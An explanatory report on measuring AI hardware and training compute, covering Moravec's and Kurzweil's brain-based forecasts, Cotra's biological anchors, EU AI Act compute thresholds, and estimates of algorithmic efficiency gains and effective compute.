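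Bottlenecks differ between chip designs. Chips like Groq's need a lot of costly on-chip memory. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, which requires a special manufacturing process. For ordinary graphics processors, low utilisation is a larger problem. A single trend in DRAM bandwidth would miss progress in the first two designs. These designs also matter commercially, since Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology.

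One objection is that the project is too broad. Following every architecture from the factory to the data centre would take more people than a small research group has, and it isn't clear who would use the results. The proposal's supporters also expect graphics processors to remain dominant until about 2028, so a single trend may be roughly accurate until then.

Another objection is that a single general measure could still work with a better unit. Computing would be measured by how many bits of uncertainty it removes about a result, much as Moravec treated it as the production of information. Multiplying an unknown number by a known zero would count as no work, because the answer is certain in advance. A chip's specification sheet would list its maximum bits per second, and the rate achieved with real data would measure delivered performance. This unit could cover chips that don't use ordinary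 floating-point arithmetic. Like MIPS, though, it would still count operations rather than finished jobs.

Separate models would probably describe present capacity better than a single total. They are less certain to give better forecasts, because the forecaster has to guess which bottlenecks engineers will remove and when. Hindcasting could test whether their forecasts beat a simple trend.

### The case for simple metrics

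According to the Bureau's 2006 guide, an export rating must be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit and a single number. Peak performance meets all four conditions. An official can check it before a chip is sold, without knowing who will use it or for what. The January 2026 rule also requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the TPP and memory bandwidth of the chips in every shipment, though it may test only a sample.

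Test programs meet these conditions less well. According to GAO's report, a LINPACK result changes with the operating system, which the exporter may not know. Industry representatives also doubted that companies would ever agree on a test, and expected designers to find ways around any that officials chose. Better software can also raise performance after the sale, possibly by a factor of two for some applications, according to the 2006 guide. A test at export could therefore understate the performance the buyer eventually gets, while peak performance remains an upper limit on the machine's arithmetic speed.

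But capping arithmetic doesn't limit other kinds of work, as Nvidia's H20 showed. Nvidia reduced whatever the current formula measured, first the bandwidth between chips and then the rate of arithmetic, and kept the rest. A regulator can respond by limiting several quantities at once, as the Bureau did in 2026 with TPP and memory bandwidth. Each limit is still easy to check, and together they make it harder to build a chip that complies but still excels at one important job.

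Forecasters have less reason to accept a simple upper limit, because they don't have to approve individual sales and they want to know how much work the world's chips actually do, which can differ from the peak by a factor of two to ten. H100 equivalents are a reasonable starting point for forecasters who state the number format, keep separate totals for arithmetic and memory bandwidth, and adjust for utilisation where companies report it.

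## Forecasts of human-level AI from the computing power of the brain

The best-known use of hardware-based metrics in AI forecasting starts from the human brain. A forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does, then extends the trend in computing per dollar to predict when a cheap computer will be that fast. This method assumes that computing will keep getting cheaper at the expected rate and that human-level AI will follow once the hardware is good enough. The first assumption could be right even if the second is wrong, so they need separate tests.

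### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina seems to check about a million points for edges and motion, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each check:

1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

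The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so matching Deep Blue would take about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but the check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

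The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the target of 100 million MIPS. Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what a person could do, so he asked when a $1,000 computer would reach the target. Computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS by 1998, which is 17.6 doublings short of the target. At those three rates, they would reach it in 2033, 2024 or 2016. Moravec predicted that $1,000 computers would be fast enough in the 2020s.

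Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his earlier forecasts used lower estimates of the brain's computing power. In 1974 he put it at 10¹² operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, got 10¹³, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The 1998 target required 100 times as much computing per dollar as the 1980s target, but the forecast date hardly moved because prices had fallen faster than he had expected.

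### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil popularised a similar forecast with a chart of calculations per second per $1,000. The chart spans electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil stresses in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) that Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Like Koh and Magee, he tracked a function across changes of device. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* lists Moravec's data among the chart's sources, so Kurzweil's curve is not independent support for Moravec's.

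Kurzweil's brain estimates were about 100 times as high as Moravec's. In his Edge talk *The Singularity*, he estimated that a brain with 100 trillion connections performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 200 per connection. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, uses 10¹⁶ and predicts that this much computing would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. For the price to fall 100,000-fold in 14 years, computing per dollar would have to double every ten months. That is much faster than the historical average because Kurzweil expected growth to keep accelerating.

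Kurzweil gave a separate date for ability. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029. He also expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

### What computing has cost since

In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil updates the chart and puts the best machine of 2023 at 130 billion calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. This meets Moravec's target in the decade Moravec predicted, but it is 77 times lower than Kurzweil's own forecast for 2023.

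Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially, but without the acceleration Kurzweil had predicted. The chart shows a doubling about every 19 months since 1939. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2033, ten years later than he forecast. In a later talk, reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements, he uses an Nvidia chip and gives a 75-quadrillion-fold gain since 1939. From the same starting point, this implies about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, only a twentieth of what he forecast for 2023.

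Even Moravec's success depends on how computing power is measured. The newest machines on Kurzweil's chart come from Google and Nvidia, whose AI chips are fastest with low-precision numbers, whereas Moravec rated recent computers with SPEC and other benchmark suites. The two measures may be close enough for running neural networks, but they are not interchangeable. AI Impacts found that between about 2011 and 2017, the 32-bit peak FLOP/s per dollar of the cheapest hardware grew at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five years.

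Kurzweil's forecast of a lower-level metric, processor clock speed, was less accurate. He used a chip-industry roadmap to project speeds for 2001–2016, and Rieber and her co-author note that actual speeds fell far short.

### How uncertain the brain estimates are

The main review of the evidence is Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the research funder Open Philanthropy. His preferred method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and each carries about 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Modelling the effect of each signal with 1 to 100 operations would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The table compares this estimate with those from other methods he considered.

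| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up Moravec's retina estimate | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Comparing image-recognition networks with the visual cortex | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Comparing communication in the brain and in supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

The two retina methods differ because the retina not only detects edges and motion but also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light, and the networks that best predict its signals need far more computing than Moravec estimated. Carlsmith gives these networks little weight because they may use many more operations than the task requires. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is less than 10%.

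Because computing per dollar grows exponentially, even large errors in the brain estimate have a limited effect on the forecast date. At Kurzweil's historical rate, computing per dollar grows tenfold about every five years. Brain estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ give forecast dates about 21 years apart, and the table's full range, from 10¹² to 10²⁰, gives dates about 41 years apart. This range is too wide to justify a particular year, but narrow enough to say that the hardware would probably arrive in the first half of this century if the trend continued.

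### Whether ability follows hardware

Moravec argued that slow hardware had held AI back. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) because laboratories bought cheaper machines. Once their computers improved, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. Vision programs could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS.

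In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) objected that these examples came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because processing speed seemed to be the main obstacle. The researchers had instead chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no reason for progress on those problems to follow the speed of computers. Moravec replied that intelligence needs both fast hardware and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and that computing power set the pace of progress at the time.

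Later AI research made the two limits less separate. Carlsmith points out that in training, developers use computation and data to produce software they wouldn't know how to write directly. More computing can therefore give a program more knowledge. This supports Moravec's view that hardware matters for most kinds of ability, though the data must also be available.

Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argued that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that working models of the brain would follow closely. Developers have instead made most of their progress by training large neural networks on data. If AI reaches human level by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, he will still have been largely wrong about how its software would be developed.

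Hardware alone is not enough for human-level AI. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 400 times the amount that Carlsmith thought would probably suffice, but nobody had a program that could use it to match a person. Moravec could answer that researchers need cheap computers to experiment with. In 1998 he also expected machines to take another half century to match people at the hardest skills, such as movement and social interaction, which would be some 20 years after the hardware became affordable.

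### From running a brain to training one

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, changed the question. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer could run a system as powerful as the brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train one. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For AI built as a neural network, she estimated training compute as:

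training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in one second of experience, and H, the "horizon", is the number of seconds of experience needed to get one useful piece of feedback. The rest of the formula gives the number of pieces of feedback the model needs, which grows with its number of parameters, P, at a rate that Cotra took from existing models.

She set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected AI designs to be less efficient. With a horizon of 32 seconds, each piece of feedback takes 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so her median for short horizons, 10³¹ FLOP, implies about 3 × 10¹³ pieces of feedback. If the model must work for 8.8 hours before it gets feedback, each piece takes about a thousand times as much computation.

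Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She used three ranges for it, along with three other comparisons with biology. She weighted each of these six anchors by her probability that it was about right for the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's operations from birth to age 32, with a large upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
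| Short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after about 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the operations in animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and some come from simple arithmetic. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, uses 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because AI systems already needed far more data than people do, then raised it again because a company would probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little computation. For the evolution anchor, she assumed 10²¹ creatures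 with the nervous systems of tiny worms, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, over 10¹⁶ seconds.

To get a date, Cotra forecast the price of computing, spending on training and improvements in algorithms. Her best guess had a median of 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares this with her conservative and aggressive forecasts, which had medians of 2090 and 2040.

### What the biological anchors got wrong

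In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast earlier, giving a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her reasons for the change included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress.

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the 2020 assumptions with figures from Epoch AI. The original model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update projected that effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by 200%.

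GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. A simplified calculation starting from that figure reaches the medium-horizon anchor in about 2041 with 3.6-fold growth a year, and in about 2031 with 10.7-fold growth. Cotra's median was later because her model combined all the anchors and limited some of the growth. Davidson's version predicted human-level AI in 2030 when John Crox put Epoch's figures into it.

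The choice of anchor mattered less, since the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the middle one barely changes the result. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist had warned that such a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress as one of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that a new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. No such shift had happened by early 2026, although he was right that the 2050 forecast was probably too late.

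Holden Karnofsky defended the report in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. But the report was a poor guide to the earliest plausible date, since it gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving by the date that forecasters typically gave in early 2026. Newer models still take hardware into account, but they use a function-based metric instead of biology to set the target. The AI Futures Project, for example, estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

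### Forecasting abilities that no test yet shows

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that forecasters still need to reason from resources. Trends in test results work well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, scores stay near zero and a trend line can put success decades or centuries away. One of Erdil's examples is Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years and extrapolated that human-level AI was a century or more away. A 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, all important abilities by 2025.

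For such tasks, Erdil uses the brain as proof of what is possible. He lists four things that should together be enough to match it:

- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run the system
- 10²⁴ FLOP to train it
- as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

Developers already had the first three for most tasks. The largest training runs had passed 10²⁴ FLOP about two years earlier without producing human-level AI, so Erdil concludes that the algorithm was missing. He therefore accepts the objection that hardware does nothing without the right algorithm, and tries to estimate how much computing power it would take to find that algorithm.

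Erdil assumes the amount of computing needed lies between what developers had already used, perhaps 10³⁰ FLOP, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a physical limit on the useful computation in evolution. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success is 3 out of 15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

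The assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely is a weaker part of this calculation than the upper limit. It is used because nobody knows how hard the algorithm is to find. Replacing the upper limit with Cotra's 10⁴¹ only raises the 20% to 27%.

Erdil's reasoning is more useful for predicting which abilities will come first. He expects AI to match people sooner on tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people especially efficient algorithms. By this reasoning, AI should match people at scientific reasoning before it matches them at perception and movement. An influential 2023 study of jobs, by contrast, treated the need for scientific skills as a sign that language models would struggle to automate a task.

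## Training compute and effective compute

Cotra and Erdil both reasoned from training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. This is a hardware-based metric because it counts the work chips do, not what the model learns from it. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better training methods. It tracks AI's abilities more closely, but is only as reliable as the estimate of how much those methods have improved.

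### Two ways to estimate training compute

Many developers don't publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method uses the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and in training it takes about four more to work out how to adjust the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) puts its training data at 15 trillion tokens:

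6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the parameters active for each token. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would overstate its training compute by a factor of 18.

The other method uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, report that Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Each has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Suppose they ran for 70 days, or about 6 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

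16,384 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × (6.05 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 70-day duration is an assumption for this example. Utilisation is often uncertain too. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20–60%, which would put the same run between 2.0 and 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can use its logs to narrow this down.

The hardware method covers every operation on the developer's own chips, including steps the first formula doesn't describe, but it can't show what each operation was for. It also misses work done on other companies' chips, for example when a developer pays to use a rival's model. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or omission.

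### Fivefold growth a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months.

Developers achieved this growth with more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Run length can't keep growing for long. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that it has increased 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On that trend, developers would reach the limit around 2027. If run length then stayed constant and the other factors kept growing at the same pace, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) predicted a further slowdown around 2029, when money or chip-factory capacity might run short.

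Forecasters adopted training compute largely because of scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources that went into it. Performance here usually means loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. Erben and colleagues show 231 language models, and those with more training compute generally had lower loss.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers used training compute for more practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an auditor can check it without seeing how the model works. Large training runs are also expensive, so a threshold mostly affects well-funded companies.

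The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The United States set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a 2023 executive order but later revoked it, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

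The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act describe both methods of estimating training compute. Developers may use either if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the thresholds still depend on developers' self-reported figures.

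A growing number of models exceed the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. About 30 public models had passed it by April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a legal compute threshold over time. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the law. It has to rise as training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the newest and most advanced models, but it has to fall as algorithms improve if the law is meant to cover every model with a given level of ability.

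The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold as technology changes but gives no formula for doing so. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the obligations on general-purpose models in force (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

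### From training compute to effective compute

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers choose a fixed result, such as a certain score on a test, and compare how much training compute an old and a new method need to reach it:

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

Researchers also call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. "Algorithmic" is a loose term here, because the gain usually includes better training data as well as better designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition of effective compute:

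effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later it trains another with four times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient. The new model's effective compute is 4 × 3 = 12 times that of the old one, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips performed only 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but the company would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ to get the same result with the old methods.

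Effective compute is therefore expressed in a hardware unit, but its value depends on a functional result, the model's performance on a test. Relative MIPS similarly sounded like a count of instructions but measured how fast a computer ran a program compared with the VAX-11/780. The reference for effective compute is the training methods of a particular year. Its value also depends on which test is used. If the company's new methods are three times as efficient at producing a model that answers general questions, but ten times as efficient for programming, the same model has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the first test and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the second.

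### Estimates of the efficiency gain

In an early estimate from image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The comparison is simple because the target never changed, but it only shows how far the compute needed for a 2012 level of accuracy fell.

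Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model that predicts a language model's performance from its size, the amount of data and the date. They attributed the improvement over time to better methods, and their estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over a decade. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and that correcting for it could substantially reduce the estimated growth. He later published a separate statistical estimate with Snodin and Becker.

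*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses scores from many benchmarks instead of loss. It first estimates how much capability rises with compute within one family of models, whose members share similar methods. This gives a slope, k. It then estimates how much capability rises each year at constant compute, Δb. The yearly efficiency gain is:

efficiency gain = e^(Δb / k)

For Meta's first LLaMA family, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, which gives a gain of about fivefold a year. Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have a large effect on the gain. If k were 0.12 and Δb stayed the same, the gain would be 12-fold a year.

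Scher (2025) avoided such formulas by choosing a level of capability and plotting the least compute that any model had needed to reach it. Each line may rest on only a few models, however. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A trend based on those two models alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 244 million a year.

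Two groups have run experiments instead. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods and extrapolated the results to larger ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained model designs from various years from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run.

The table shows the gains per year. The ranges are 95% intervals, except for Patel and Han's, which extends one standard deviation on either side of the estimate. The figures for the three statistical models and for Scher come from Epoch AI's review.

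| Study | Method | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model, loss | 3× (1.5–64×) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3× (2–40×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model, many benchmarks | 6× (2–50×) |
| Scher | Least compute for a given capability | 16× (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× |
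| Patel and Han | Small experiments | 1.57× (1.49–1.65×) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of efficiency gains, all about three- or fourfold a year. It argues that their agreement is misleading, because two are about training and the third is about running a finished model.

Epoch AI's reviewer guesses that algorithmic efficiency improves about tenfold a year once all stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this means effective compute grows about 50-fold a year, with a range of 10- to 250-fold. After two years, the high and low figures for effective compute differ by a factor of 625, while training compute alone is far less uncertain.

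### Gains that depend on scale

A single figure for a new method's efficiency gain is valid only if the method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017, with the Transformers that replaced them. The models were tiny, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run.

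When the two curves are extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements cut it by a factor of 2.6. Together, these changes give a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. At small scales, the gain from the same changes is less than 100-fold.

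If the efficiency gain from a design grows with scale, effective compute can rise faster than training compute without any new ideas. Suppose a design is 10 times as efficient as its predecessor in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 20 times as efficient in a run of 10²² FLOP. A company that uses this design and moves from the smaller run to the larger one increases its training compute 100-fold and its effective compute 200-fold. A forecaster would record a doubling in efficiency, although the design had not changed. If growth in training compute slowed, this part of the growth in efficiency would slow too.

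The measured efficiency gain also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models with two older designs. The efficiency gain grew by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stayed at a factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers. An index that uses an old reference can therefore show rapid progress even when current methods have stopped improving.

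These experiments are good evidence that the advantage of Transformers grows with scale over the range tested. The total of 3,360 is much less certain, because it requires extending the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change the total a lot. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the extrapolation.

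The experiments also show that multiplying the gains from separate improvements can overstate their combined effect. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model designs. These multiply to 44-fold, but the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over the six years.

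Patel and Han's results may understate the value of better designs at the frontier. Many design changes keep very large runs from breaking down but don't save compute in small ones. Careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from worse material. The experiment also measured ability on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and other tests could give a different split.

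### Reinforcement learning and cheap post-training

The formula of six operations per parameter per token describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task and the developer rewards the good ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model writes ten attempts of equal length and learns from only one, then for each token in that one, generating all ten takes 20 operations per parameter and learning takes 6. The usual formula would count only the 6 and miss more than three-quarters of the computation.

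This matters more as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 20% of its compute after pre-training, according to Erben and colleagues. Each operation can also add more capability in one stage than in the other. Ho and Berg estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have achieved.

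Some post-training uses very little compute. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B that its developers trained further on comparisons between better and worse answers. This step took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, an 80,000th of the original training compute, and raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the EU guidelines normally make a company that modifies someone else's model responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A step like Tülu's would fall far below that limit, even if it changed a dangerous ability.

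### Compute at answering time

A model can also perform better if it uses more compute to answer each question, for example by reasoning for longer or by writing several answers and choosing the best. The same trained model therefore has several levels of ability, depending on how much its user spends. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, adjusts effective compute for this:

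adjusted compute = effective training compute × ι^(1/m)

Here ι (iota) is the increase in answering-time compute, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of answering-time compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. *GATE* puts m between about 1 and 2. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each answer uses 100 times the normal compute. If m is 2, the model performs like one with 100^(1/2) = 10 times the training compute, or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If m is 1, it performs like one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

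This model would be below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP even though it could perform like a model well above the threshold. *Beyond Training* finds that neither the EU Act nor the revoked American order bases any obligation on the compute used for answering.

According to *GATE*, most techniques that use extra compute at inference can replace only one or two orders of magnitude of training compute, and combinations of them rarely replace more than a few. A company also pays for the extra compute with every answer, whereas it pays for training once. A fair comparison between models would need two numbers, training compute and compute per answer, instead of one.

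### Distillation, synthetic data and number formats

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That is an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold if only DistilBERT's own training run is counted, but DistilBERT needed a trained BERT to imitate, and the two runs together took about 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities without showing how to reach new ones, so the usual meaning of effective compute doesn't apply to it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for a similar reason.

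Synthetic data (text written by another model) raises the same problem. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the official explanation of the EU threshold includes the compute used to generate such data. Erben and colleagues' method would exclude it, because a developer can reuse the data for many models and an auditor may not be able to tell which model wrote it. The two rules could give very different totals for the same model.

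Number formats have caused fewer problems for compute comparisons so far. A model trained with 16-bit numbers performs almost as well as one trained with the same number of 32-bit operations, and training takes about half as long, so FLOP is still a reasonable unit for comparing the two. Extreme formats are harder to compare. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each parameter in about one bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the 6 in the usual formula to 0.16. They base this on energy use (0.20 picojoules instead of 7.66), so the adjusted figure would measure energy rather than operations.

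All of these adjustments require information that developers often keep secret. Of the companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about training methods or compute when Erben and colleagues wrote their study. Epoch AI's summary lists the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a company could have trained a larger model without saying so.

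### How good a measure is it?

*GATE* defends effective compute as a simplification. The measure leaves out details such as the availability of data, but few other factors predict AI progress as well at large scales. Erben and colleagues make a similar case for using training compute in regulation, calling it the best available proxy for a model's abilities before release.

A broader economic study supports a more limited version of this view. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model research output as:

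output = A × (computing resources)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

Douglas and Verstyuk estimate that doubling computing resources raises output by about 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by about 74%. Computing still contributes most of the growth because it doubles every two years, which by itself doubles output every ten years, about the rate at which papers and patents grew. Benchmark results improved faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years, which Douglas and Verstyuk think may be because AI's share of all computing rose. Their results also suggest that omitting researchers from a forecast would be a serious mistake if their number or productivity changed sharply.

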